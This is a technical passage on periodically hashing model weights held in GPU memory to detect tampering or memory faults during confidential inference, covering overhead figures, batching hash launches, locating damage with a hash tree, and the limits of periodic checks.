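Periodic hashing on the GPU detects both kinds of change and avoids most of the difficulty with final-layout digests. The server can hash each GPU's memory right after a verified load, keep the result in private host memory as a reference, and compare later hashes with it. The reference has to match only this load, so it doesn't matter that another machine would have different bytes.

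The table extends the earlier estimate for a 30-second interval to longer intervals and to Sentry's lower speed. At that speed, each GPU needs 1.05 seconds to hash its share of the example. The average delay is the mean time that a change occurring at a random moment stays undetected.

| Time between checks | GPU time, cuPQC | GPU time, Sentry | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 0.6% | 3.5% | 15 s |
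| 5 min | 0.06% | 0.35% | 2.5 min |
| 1 h | 0.005% | 0.03% | 30 min |

The server can hash a small part of the weights between requests, because hashing everything at once would delay requests until the hash finished. It should hash many tensors in each GPU launch, because launches are slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds per launch on one GPU, and a total of 31 microseconds per launch with eight GPUs in use. Launching a separate hash for each of 50,000 tensors would therefore take 1.6 seconds in launch time alone on the eight-GPU machine.

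If the server keeps one level of the hash tree as well as the root, it can locate the damage. One digest for every 1,024 blocks of 8 KB takes 264 KB per GPU and narrows a fault to about 8 MB. The server can then reload the affected layer from verified files. It has to requantize the whole slice, since the scale depends on all the numbers in it. If the same part fails again, the memory is probably faulty.

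The server also has to update its reference values whenever it deliberately changes the weights, such as after reload_weights or after moving experts between GPUs to balance the load. The new values are only as trustworthy as the check on the new weights, so code that can update the values without verifying the source of the weights would let an attacker make a tampered model pass the integrity check.

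Periodic checks can miss an attacker who can write to GPU memory, because the attacker could change the weights for one request and restore them before the next hash. They also miss a bit flip during a calculation, which can produce a wrong answer without altering the stored weights. Random faults in the stored weights usually stay until something overwrites them, so even an hourly check limits how long the server gives wrong answers, and it adds almost no overhead.
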